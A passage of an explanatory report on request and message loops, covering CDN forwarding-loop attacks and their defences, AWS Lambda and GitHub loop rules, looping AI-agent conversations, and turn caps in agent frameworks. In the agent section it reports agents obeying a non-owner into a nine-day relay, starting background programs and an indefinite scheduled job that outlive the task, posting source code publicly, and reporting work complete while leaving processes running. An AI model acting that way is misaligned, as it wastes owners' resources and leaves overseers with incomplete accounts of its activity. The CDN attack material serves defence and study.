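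*QUIC Transport Protocol* (Iyengar and Thomson, 2021), the finished standard, includes a section on looping in its rules for resets. Yet most of the servers in Pan and colleagues' later count use QUIC, so either many programs break those rules or they loop through some other kind of message.

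## Loop markers in web delivery networks and cloud functions

Many websites pay a content delivery network (CDN) to answer visitors' requests. A CDN has servers around the world that store copies of its customers' pages, images and videos. Each request goes to a nearby CDN server, which sends the stored copy if it has one. Otherwise, the CDN server forwards the request to the website's own server, called the origin, and passes the answer back.

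The CDN server finds the origin by reading the website's name in the request's header and looking up the address the customer entered for that name. This address can belong to another CDN. *Preventing Malicious Request Loops*, a post by Sullivan for the CDN company Cloudflare, describes customers who stack several CDNs, for example one to block attacks and another to store copies.

A loop forms if the last service in the stack is configured to use the first as its origin. With two CDNs, A forwards every request it can't answer to B, and B forwards it back to A. The hop limit in Internet packets does not stop the loop, because each server opens a new connection to the next one and sends new packets with fresh counters. But the servers are still passing on the same web request, so a mark in its header can reveal the loop.

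### Sixteen networks in 2016

*Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks*, a paper by Chen, Jiang and colleagues at the 2016 NDSS security conference, reported that all 16 commercial CDNs tested were vulnerable to some form of loop. An attack would have cost very little, since 11 of the companies required only an email address to open a free or trial account.

Nine of the networks could detect loops. To find out how each one did so, the researchers put their own server into a loop with it and removed or changed header fields. If a loop that normally stopped quickly continued without a particular field, they concluded that the network relied on that field.

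| Network | What it added to the request | When it rejected the request |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | A count of hops | Above 12 hops |
| Tencent | A count of hops | Above 6 hops |
| Alibaba, CloudFront, Level3 | The server's name, in the standard Via field | If Via already contained certain text |
| Fastly | The server's name, in a field of its own | If the same name was already there |
| Incapsula | An internal identifier, in a field of its own | If the field was already there |
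| Baidu, Cloudflare | The server's address, and a field of their own | If the address or the field was already there |

Akamai and Tencent counted up to a maximum, as email servers do. The other seven CDNs with loop detection used path records or simple markers of an earlier visit, so they could stop a request soon after it came back. These methods worked as long as the request stayed inside one company's network. In the seven CDNs without loop detection, a request could circulate among the company's own servers.

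When a loop ran through several companies, all nine methods could fail. Most of them used a company's own field, which other companies had no reason to preserve. The standard field, Via, was also unsafe, because three networks relied on it and four others replaced its contents. Another network let its customers write rules that deleted any field. A request could therefore return to a CDN without the marker from its earlier visit, and the CDN would forward it again. Deleting a hop count had the same effect, because the next server to count hops started again from zero.

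Fastly also let customers delete fields, but not the ones its own servers had added. A customer's settings at Fastly therefore could not hide a loop from Fastly, though settings at another company still could.

The networks offered these features for legitimate uses. Rules for deleting fields, for example, were part of a service for filtering web traffic. Baidu told the researchers that it had seen a few real loop attacks and had responded by adding its own detection field. It had not foreseen that other CDNs' behaviour could make the attacks possible again.

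### Loops that ended by accident

Some loops ended without working detection because the request header became too long. Thirteen of the 16 CDNs lengthened the header every time they forwarded a request, usually by adding an address to a list, and all 16 rejected requests whose headers exceeded a maximum size.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their own machine by setting Nginx, a widely used web server program, to forward a request to itself. The request looped 511 times in about a tenth of a second, then exceeded Nginx's limit of 8 kilobytes for one header field. The size limit thus acted as a hop limit of about 500. After the researchers removed the size limit, the request looped 28,231 times in five seconds and stopped only when the machine ran out of port numbers for new connections.

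Timeouts ended other loops. A CDN server that gets no answer eventually closes its connection to the next server. If each server in turn then closes its own onward connection, the closures travel round the loop faster than the request and catch up with it. But seven of the CDNs kept the onward connection open after the previous server had disconnected, and one such server in the loop is enough to keep the request circulating. Fastly and CDN77 told the researchers that they kept connections open to improve performance.

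A loop can therefore escape both limits if one server resets the growing fields and another ignores closed connections. The researchers tested this with a loop through three CDNs and their own server, which delayed each pass by 0.6 seconds to limit the load. A single request circulated for more than five hours and passed through their server 17,266 times, about once a second. It apparently stopped because of a connection problem between Cloudflare and the researchers' server.

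Retries could increase the traffic in a loop. When CloudFront, Amazon's CDN, received no answer from an origin, it sent the request again after 30 seconds and once more after 60. Since a request in a loop gets no answer, each retry added another copy to the loop. In one test, a single request had become 3,096 requests by the time the researchers stopped the loop after 156 seconds.

The answer to a looping request could do more damage than the request. An answer returns through every connection the request used, so if a request has gone round 50 times before an attacker lets it reach a real server, the answer goes round 50 times on its way back. The answer may also be a large file, even if the request is only a few hundred bytes long. In a test against their own server, the researchers sent three small requests and answered each with a one-megabyte file. The server received about 224 megabytes,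 or 74 times what they had sent.

### From Via to a shared field

Chen and colleagues recommended that all CDNs use the same field for loop detection and protect it from tampering. They suggested the Via field because, under the web's standards, forwarders already had to add themselves to it and were supposed to leave other organisations' entries alone.

They also described measures that one company could take without waiting for the rest, although each had a weakness:

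- A CDN could give its field an encrypted name that changes from request to request, so that a customer's rule at another company can't single it out. A rule that deletes everything except a few approved fields would still remove it.
- A CDN could limit the traffic from each customer or address. Attackers can spread a loop over many accounts, and Cloudflare feared that they could also push another CDN's address over the limit, which would affect innocent customers who use both companies.
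- A CDN could refuse to forward requests to other CDNs. It would need an accurate list of their addresses, and it would prevent customers from stacking services for good reasons.

*Forwarding Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (Wassermann, 2016), a public security warning from the CERT Coordination Center, reported that CDNs were introducing their own countermeasures.

Sullivan explained that Cloudflare chose the Via field, adding the name "cloudflare" to it in every request it forwarded and returning an error if a request arrived with that name already there. He acknowledged that this could not protect Cloudflare by itself, because a request would look new each time if another service in the loop deleted the field. A single company that did so could endanger all the others.

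Cloudflare had to switch off the Via check shortly after introducing it, for a different reason. Some web servers treat a Via field as a sign that the request came through a forwarder, and by default they do not compress their replies to forwarders. Sullivan had already mentioned this problem and referred customers to instructions for changing the setting. According to Cloudflare's *Preventing Request Loops Using CDN-Loop* (2019), compression failed for about 8% of the company's enterprise customers, which made transfers much larger and caused widespread problems for their servers.

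Cloudflare then relied on two fields that carry the visitor's address. It added them to each request it forwarded and rejected requests that arrived with them, so a request could not pass through its network twice. This also blocked some legitimate traffic, because Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers, can send further requests through the network to assemble a page. Customers who needed a second pass had to alter their requests by hand to avoid the check, so the strict rule gave even honest customers a reason to tamper with the marker.

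Engineers at Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare designed a new field, CDN-Loop, which older software did not already use for something else. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) specify it in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)*, the standard RFC 8586. Each CDN should add its own identifier, either a hostname it controls or a pseudonym others are unlikely to choose, to every request it generates or forwards. When a request arrives, the CDN checks the field for its own identifier, much as a network using BGP looks for its own number in a route.

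The standard leaves each CDN to decide what to do when it finds its own identifier. The CDN can reject the request at once or allow a few more passes. It can also attach parameters to its entry, for instance to record how many times it has handled the request. Cloudflare's developers wanted this flexibility because of the trouble with Workers.

CDNs that follow the standard must not let customers modify or remove the CDN-Loop field. Ludin and colleagues designed it for loops that customers create, by accident or on purpose, so customers can't be allowed to control it. Other forwarders also have to leave the field in place. According to the standard, forwarders generally leave unknown fields alone, but some programs may need to add CDN-Loop to a list of fields they never delete.

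A CDN can't treat the field as proof of an earlier visit, because anyone can send a request that already contains the CDN's name. In most cases this would probably only make the sender's own request fail, but Ludin and colleagues tell CDNs to make sure that attackers can't exploit their response to the field. They mention that a CDN could sign its entry, but they don't define a method. A signature would expose a forged entry but not the deletion of the whole field, because a request without the field looks like a first visit. A CDN that lets customers delete the field therefore remains a danger even to companies that follow the standard.

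### Current practice among CDNs

No later study appears to have repeated the 2016 tests on a similar scale, and the networks may behave differently now. CDN77, for example, told Chen and colleagues that it would stop resetting Via. D'Arienzo and Gracco reviewed the attacks in *A Survey on CDN Vulnerability to DoS Attacks* (2023) but took their comparison of CDNs from the earlier study. They concluded that a shared identifier would still need perfect coordination among companies to work.

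Several companies and programs use CDN-Loop. Cloudflare uses it to block requests that have entered its network more than a set number of times. Envoy, an open-source program for forwarding web traffic, has an optional filter that counts how often a CDN's identifier appears in the field. By default, the filter rejects a request if the identifier appears at all, according to Envoy's page *CDN-Loop header*, but administrators can allow more appearances. There seem to be no figures on how many CDNs add the field or still let customers remove it.

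Fastly can't reject a request at the first appearance of its name. Fastly's *CDN-Loop* explains that a single ordinary visit can add up to four "Fastly" entries, because some customers' requests pass through several of the company's servers on the way to the origin. Fastly also still has its own field, which identifies the customer's configuration, the data centre and the individual server. The company calls each such configuration a "service", and Fastly rejects a request as a loop if it exceeds any of three limits:

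- 3 earlier visits to the same data centre for the same service
- 6 different Fastly services so far
- 20 earlier handoffs from one Fastly service to another

These limits let customers connect several services deliberately, but they can also stop a request that is not looping. A website may depend on an outside company that also uses Fastly, and a long enough chain of such companies exceeds the limits.

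Fastly has a separate check for requests that return directly to the machine and service they have just left. In the support discussion *503 error*, tappoyo described a website where this check was constantly rejecting requests. The website's server was calling itself through Fastly, which sent the calls straight back. The owner traced the fault to an unnecessary hop in the server's configuration. The error had at first looked like a Fastly problem, and the hosting company had referred it there.

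### The count in AWS Lambda

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, deals with similar loops among its own services. One of them, Lambda, runs a piece of a customer's code, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, the result triggers the function again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* warns that such a loop can lead to unexpected charges and use all the capacity available to the customer's account. Programmers often cause one by using the same value for the function's input and output.

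The function may write a new message on each round of the loop, so a count attached to a single message would restart each time, as it does in email. AWS avoids this by carrying the count over from the event that triggers a function to the event that the function sends. The count, which AWS calls the "lineage", is part of the tracing data that AWS services attach to events. When the function sends something through a recent version of AWS's software library, the count goes with it and increases.

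After a function has run about 16 times in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. Events from other sources can still trigger the function. If the blocked event came from a queue, the queue may deliver it again, and Lambda blocks it each time until the queue reaches its retry limit. If the customer has set up a dead-letter queue, which holds failed messages for inspection, the event then goes there. Using the dead-letter queue as another trigger for the same function creates a second loop, which Lambda also stops.

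At launch, AWS's loop protection covered loops between Lambda, a queue service and a notification service (AWS, 2023). It now also covers the file storage service S3, custom channels in the event service EventBridge, and functions that call one another directly. AWS announced on 31 August 2026 that the feature was available in all its commercial regions (AWS, 2026). It is free and on by default.

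Lambda's loop detection still has gaps, even though AWS runs all the services involved. It can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. It also misses loops if the function uses a version of the library that predates support for the count. AWS provides the library, but customers choose which version to use.

Fan-out also makes the limit much less strict, as it does with forked phone calls. If a function sends two messages to its own queue each time it runs, and each message carries its own copy of the count, the function can run 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 times even though no chain is longer than 16 runs.

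Some customers build loops deliberately. For example, a function might fetch one page of a long list from another company, then put a message in its own queue to fetch the next page. The loop would end at the last page, but Lambda would stop it after about 16 pages. Customers once had to ask AWS support to turn off loop protection for their whole account. AWS (2024) introduced a setting for individual functions, so customers can now allow one deliberate loop without removing protection from their other functions. AWS still advises against such designs, because a mistake in the condition that ends the loop can be expensive.

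Turning off detection also turns off the metric for blocked runs, which Lambda otherwise reports as soon as it stops a loop. Email alerts and notices on the customer's account page can take up to three and a half hours. AWS recommends separate alarms for unusual activity and spending. These alarms can also reveal loops through services that don't carry the count.

### GitHub's built-in token

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, stops most accidental loops before a second run. Its customers can write workflows, scripts that run automatically after an event such as a push (an upload of new code). Without protection, a workflow that runs after every push, corrects the code's formatting and pushes the result would start itself again.

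To change the customer's code store, a workflow needs a token, a credential that shows what it may do. GitHub supplies one called GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* states the general rule that events caused with this token do not start new workflow runs. The token therefore acts as an origin marker showing that a workflow made the change, so the workflow does not have to add a label and can't remove one.

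The rule used to have no exceptions, according to an older version of GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*. The current version has two:

- A workflow can use the token to send either of two "dispatch" events, which always start a run. A programmer has to request these events explicitly, so they are less likely to cause a loop by accident, but a workflow that dispatches itself could still run again and again.
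- A workflow can use the token to open, update or reopen a pull request, a proposal to merge new code. This creates runs that wait until a person with permission to change the code approves them. The change lets projects test code that an automated tool has proposed, while the approval step prevents the runs from triggering each other endlessly.

The second exception does not appear in the documentation for GitHub Enterprise Server 3.20, a version that organisations run on their own machines.

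Customers who want one workflow to start another can use a different credential, such as a personal access token, which belongs to a human user. GitHub then handles the event like any other, and pull requests no longer wait for approval. If the formatting workflow pushed its changes with a personal token, the push would start the workflow again, and the loop would end only if the workflow stopped pushing when nothing was left to correct. GitHub makes customers responsible for avoiding such loops and reminds them that unintended runs cost money.

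### Who controls the path

Chen and colleagues attributed CDNs' vulnerability to loops partly to the lack of "a single point of administrative control". Each CDN could add its own marker to a request and check for it later, but in between, the request passed through companies that had not promised to preserve the marker. The CDNs had little reason to delete it, since a loop uses up their own capacity too. The danger came from customers, who could choose the route and, at some companies, delete header fields.

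A single operator can make all its services carry the same marker without asking competitors to agree, but it has to add support to each service. AWS's count covers loops through its queue service but not through DynamoDB, although AWS controls both. The CDNs, which did need competitors to agree, took about three years after the 2016 study to publish a shared replacement for the Via field, even though Via had been in their standards from the start.

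GitHub's rule is harder to defeat because GitHub checks the credential a workflow uses to make a change, so it doesn't depend on another system copying a marker. But if a workflow asks an outside service to correct some code, and that service uploads the result with its own credentials, GitHub receives what looks like an ordinary push and can start the workflow again. An AI agent using its own account would have the same effect. To stop that loop, the outside service would have to pass on a marker that GitHub recognises, or GitHub or the service would have to limit the number of runs or the money spent on them.

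## AI agents that kept talking

An AI agent can recognise a goodbye, so it could end a conversation that a vacation program would continue. In experiments, some agents have stopped within minutes and others have carried on for days. The outcome has depended largely on their instructions and on whether the software around them gave them a way to stop.

### Four attempts to start a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and rewrite its instruction files. It could also use email and the chat service Discord. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and other software.

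OpenClaw can start an agent without a new message. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can also run scheduled tasks, known as cron jobs. Both features were unreliable during the study, and people initiated most of what the agents did.

The looping test followed a false alarm. Some of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, called Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone who did not own the agents made four requests over Discord, using Flux and another agent, Ash. Both ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model.

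Ash was first asked to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. It found one changed file, kept checking less and less often for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.

The researcher next asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file, a trap in which every check would cause a new change. Ash did not loop, but it started two background programs with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash mentioned wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. It left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

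For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux was also receiving its own Discord messages and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy. The out-of-office responder at RIPE had similarly answered its own notice. Ash described the error correctly but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

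Only the last attempt produced a long exchange. The researcher told both agents to act as relays, responding to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The opening question was about how agents can coordinate. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The agents designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a "skill", a set of instructions for later use. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

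This is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves. Both agents were following an instruction to answer every message with a question, which creates a reply loop. The amount of text was also small. At the usual rate of about three quarters of an English word per token, 60,000 tokens is about 45,000 words, or 5,000 a day. Even at $25 per million tokens, it would have cost $1.50, or more if the count leaves out earlier messages that the models had to process again.

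More seriously, a person with no authority over the agents could start the exchange with a simple request, and it ran for more than a week before the owner intervened. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

### An agent with no way to leave

Ash had more trouble stopping in another of the study's cases. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy Ash offered, and finally demanded that it leave the Discord server. Ash agreed, then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever somebody new addressed it.

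Ash could not mute the channel or stop its own processing. In a typical chat program, an incoming message starts the model, and the program posts whatever text the model produces, so even a refusal to answer is posted as a reply. Shapira and colleagues point out that even an agent with perfect judgement would fail here without a mute function.

OpenClaw lets an agent stay silent during its half-hourly checks. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a set code, which the software discards instead of posting. An agent in a conversation needs a similar output that the software treats as silence, especially when the other party is also an agent, because each goodbye can otherwise trigger another.

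### Models left to converse

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested conversations both with and without a way to leave. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing, describes 200 conversations between two copies of Opus 4. Each lasted 30 turns and began with a minimal instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In nearly all, the copies soon began discussing consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By the 30th turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a condition the conversations repeatedly drifted into.

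When the two copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually finished before the spiritual phase. Much of the strange material in the longer conversations may therefore have appeared only because the experiment required more turns.

Anthropic found little sign that an agent that can leave conversations will also abandon useful work. It gave Claude Opus 4 the same ability in conversations with 850 simulated users. The model most often ended conversations that involved harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content, and was least likely to end ordinary ones about coding or legal questions.

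Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discussed the pattern in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman said that the models reach a natural stopping point in their discussion, begin to express gratitude, and then drift into the blissful state. He largely accepted the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that training gives the model a slight tendency towards warmth and openness, which each copy reflects back to the other in a stronger form. An interviewer objected that such a feedback loop should make the messages increasingly intense, whereas very long conversations calm down until they are almost empty. Fish agreed that the model's distinct phases were interesting and did not fit a simple build-up.

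Agents with a task are less likely to drift this way, but some still do. In automated safety tests where Claude Opus 4 was given a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns.

Later models ended up elsewhere. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations for each of several models, again with 30 turns between two copies:

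| Model | How many of its conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

In one Mythos Preview conversation, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One wrote that it would not answer if another symbol came. The other thanked it and called its own message the last word. The first replied with a turtle emoji. Both had written an ending to the conversation, but the experiment kept passing messages between them.

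A very simple partner can also keep a model replying. When a user sent Mythos Preview only "hi", over and over, it typically remarked on the repetition for the first seven or so turns, then told increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or "hi". In an earlier one-off test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned the user that it would stop responding, then replied "[No response]". A person would understand this as silence, but a vacation program without reply memory would answer it.

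Models from other companies show some of the same behaviour. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of seven models talked to each other for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual or symbolic exchanges within the first 30 messages. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that the blissful ending disappeared with its 4.5 generation. But the two teams used different prompts and categories, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted compressed symbolic messages, which Anthropic may have classed as emoji exchanges.

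Two different models can influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it tended towards its own typical style, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer in meaning and style than the final messages each produced with its own copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself. Testing an agent with a copy of itself therefore gives only a partial idea of how it will behave with somebody else's agent.

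Conversations can also become repetitive without any training in politeness. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, two models without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. Each wrote 25 messages of at most 50 tokens and saw only the other's latest message. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. One that began with railway stations at night became a list of local shops and offices that the writer liked to visit. With such short messages and no memory of earlier ones, the models had little to keep them on topic, so the 70% rate is a poor estimate of how often current agents repeat themselves.

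Nearly all these experiments fixed the number of turns in advance, so they show what models write when a conversation goes on too long. Only the Anthropic test that let models end the conversation shows when they would stop.

### Agents with work to do

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop at the company's office run by a Claude-based agent called Claudius. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been talking all night, without a fixed number of turns or an order to keep talking. Their business updates had given way to messages about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answered with an "ultimate final confirmation".

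This is better evidence of an accidental loop than the nine-day relay, because nobody had asked for an endless conversation. The agents did have a standing reason to write to each other, and each answered the other's congratulations. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more forceful instructions. It does not report how many nights the agents spent this way or what the messages cost.

Studies of failed tasks also find repetition. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building systems of several agents. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they sorted the failures into 14 kinds. An earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists unnecessary repetition among that version's 14 kinds of failure, and problems with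 ending a task within one of its three broader groups. Repetition here includes a single agent redoing a finished step as well as two agents answering each other.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) explains why developers find such repetition hard to trace. An agent that repeats a step may not contradict itself or report an error. It never finishes, and the system often stops only because a time limit runs out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In one part of a benchmark, the surrounding software, rather than any agent, ended nearly half the runs.

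Agents can also stop too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found premature agreement in 59.6% of them. An instruction to wrap up quickly might prevent some loops but make this problem worse. All these studies examined failed runs, so their figures do not show how often agents loop in ordinary use.

### How these loops differ from older ones

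Older responders mostly send the same text each time, or text from a template, so a program can catch them by comparing each message with earlier ones, as Oracle's customer-service software does. AI agents can repeat themselves in different words. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" among agents that try to sell a service to an automated gatekeeper. Each message is fluent and relevant, but the gatekeeper rejects it, and the agent rewords the same approach and tries again.

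A program can look for repeated meaning instead. Maiti and colleagues used a separate model to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two messages with embeddings s and t, they calculated the distance

D(s, t) = 1 − (s · t) / (|s| |t|),

where s · t is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |s| is the length of s as a vector. The distance is zero if the two lists point in the same direction. If it stayed below a cutoff for several steps in a row, the program marked the conversation as repetitive. This gave a clearer signal than counting shared words, which can miss a paraphrase.

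The cutoff is a matter of judgement. Maiti and colleagues chose theirs by comparison with conversations that people had labelled. A check of this kind could wrongly flag two agents making steady progress through a long list of similar orders, because their messages might have nearly the same meaning. It could also miss the relay between Ash and Flux, because their subject kept developing.

That relay also shows how an exchange can develop a purpose that nobody gave it. When two vacation programs reply to each other, they produce only notices, so anyone who checks the mailbox can see the problem. Ash and Flux produced a protocol and a set of instructions, which look like the results of a project. Their owner could recognise the work as waste only by knowing that nobody had requested it. A rule that stops agents when they no longer produce anything new would not have stopped Ash and Flux.

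Each round can also cost more than the last. A vacation program spends the same small effort on its thousandth notice as on its first, whereas a language model normally rereads the conversation before it replies. Suppose two agents exchange 100 messages of 300 tokens each. They write 30,000 tokens, but reread

300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 1,485,000 tokens.

Doubling the number of messages would roughly quadruple the rereading. OpenClaw compresses the older part of a long conversation, which slows this growth.

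Finally, an agent can leave jobs and programs running after the conversation ends. If the owner had closed the Discord channel to stop the relay, Flux's scheduled job could still have kept checking for messages. The two programs that Ash started to monitor a file did not depend on a conversation. To end such activity, an owner has to find every job and program the agent created, but the agent may have reported only that the task was complete.

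A scheduled job can also start a new conversation, where any message count may restart from zero, as the hop count does in a new email. Agent software offers limits on turns, time and money, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that a loop can continue indefinitely if none of them covers the whole path from the agent's actions back to the agent.

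## Turn caps in agent software

Most software kits for building AI agents include a turn cap, a maximum number of model calls, steps or messages in one run. Ordinary code keeps the count and stops the run, so the cap does not depend on the model detecting a loop. Because the kits count different things, a cap of 25 in one can allow much more work than the same cap in another.

### What the frameworks count

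OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the OpenAI Agents SDK runs an agent in a loop. The software calls the model. If the model asks for tools, such as a web search, the software runs them, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with that agent. The run ends when the model writes an answer of the required type without asking for a tool. Each model call, together with the tools it requests, is one turn, and a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error. The default maximum is 10, according to a copy of the reference published by Tessl.

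One turn can involve a lot of work because a model may call many tools at once. *maxIterations*, a reference page for the TanStack kit, states that the kit's cap counts model turns and advises programmers who need to limit tool calls to add a separate check.

LangGraph, made by LangChain, arranges an agent's work as a graph, with arrows from each step to the possible next ones. Steps that run at the same time form a "super-step", and the recursion limit caps the number of super-steps in one run. LangChain gives the default limit as 25, after which LangGraph raises an error. The simplest loop that triggers this error in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* consists of two steps that lead to each other, with no exit.

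Programmers can easily misjudge how much work this allows. On LangChain's forum, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had finished normally under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained that each model call takes one super-step and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel. The run had therefore used about 34. Some of the checks that a programmer can attach before or after a model call also take a super-step each. With c such checks per model call, and one super-step to start, a run with N model calls uses

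1 + N(1 + c) + (N − 1) = N(2 + c)

super-steps. At the default of 25, an agent without checks can make 12 model calls, but an agent with one check before each call and one after it can make only 6. A programmer who adds two safety checks therefore halves the work the agent can do, unless the programmer also raises the limit.

LangChain's newer agent software has separate caps on model calls and tool calls, which a programmer has to switch on. According to LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, the model-call cap can apply to a single run or to a thread, a saved conversation whose count carries over between runs.

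The CrewAI framework has a maximum number of iterations. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, offers both a maximum number of turns and a function that decides whether a message should end the conversation. Programmers often write this function to look for an agreed stop phrase. Unlike a turn limit, this check depends on the agents' wording. Two agents that say goodbye in other words will carry on, and an agent that only quotes the phrase can end the conversation too soon.

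| Limit | What it counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, maximum turns | Model calls, each with its tools | 10 | An error, or an answer the programmer has prepared |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Super-steps | 25 | An error |
| LangChain, model-call limit | Model calls in a run or thread | None | The run ends quietly, or with an error |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | Tool calls in a run or thread | None | The software blocks further calls and the run continues, unless the programmer chooses an error or a stop |

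A limit set in code also has to take effect on the machine that runs the program. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf had set LangGraph's limit to 100, which worked on rkauf's own machine, but the program still stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. The mistake was easy to notice because the limit was too strict. If a limit is accidentally too loose, the error can go unnoticed for a long time, since most runs finish well before they reach it.

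### A cap must cover the path that repeats

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-SCAN, a program that searches an agent's source code for possible endless loops without running the agent. It looks for a path that leads back to its start and passes through something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the conversation history. It then checks whether an effective limit applies to that path. Programmers often connect agents through a framework's settings and never write an explicit loop, so IAL-SCAN also has to account for how eight frameworks pass work from one step to the next.

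A loop can continue indefinitely even if the code contains a cap. Suppose a reviewing agent sends unsatisfactory drafts back to a writing agent. A cap of 10 turns on the writing agent limits the work on each draft but not the number of drafts. IAL-SCAN also does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit, because the model may never produce the output needed to exit.

The researchers found such a case in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, and each one lengthens the conversation the model has to reread. If a loop like this runs inside a single LangGraph step, the recursion limit cannot stop it, because the count does not rise until the step finishes.

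The study covered 6,549 Python projects on GitHub, each with at least one star (a user's bookmark). The code analysis produced 340 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that IAL-SCAN failed to recognise. The confirmed cases included 17 retries without a limit, 16 repeated tool calls, and 14 conversations among several agents without a turn limit.

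The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, but the share with such a flaw is probably higher. The researchers found seven cases that IAL-SCAN had missed, but they looked only in the 264 projects where it had already produced a candidate. The language model's filtering also varied, with three repetitions of the analysis finding 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases.

These figures do not measure how often agents loop in operation, because a program may permit an endless loop even if its model nearly always exits after two or three rounds. IAL-SCAN also cannot detect agents that make no progress for reasons invisible in the code, such as one that keeps rewording an offer after each rejection.

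### Caps that multiply

When one agent starts another, their caps multiply. Suppose an outer agent has a cap of 10 rounds and in each round starts an inner agent with a cap of 25 steps. The inner count begins at zero each time, so the inner agent can take 10 × 25 = 250 steps in all. A third layer multiplies the total again, and so does an outer agent that starts several inner agents in one round. If each inner step costs five cents, the totals are:

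| Arrangement | Most inner steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One inner run | 25 | $1.25 |
| 10 outer rounds, with one inner run in each | 250 | $12.50 |
| 10 outer rounds, with three inner runs in each | 750 | $37.50 |
| The same, with a supervisor that runs the whole task up to four times | 3,000 | $150.00 |

All these runs end eventually, but nobody chose 3,000 as a reasonable number of steps. The people who set the limits of 3, 4, 10 and 25 may never have multiplied them, especially if they worked on different parts of the program.

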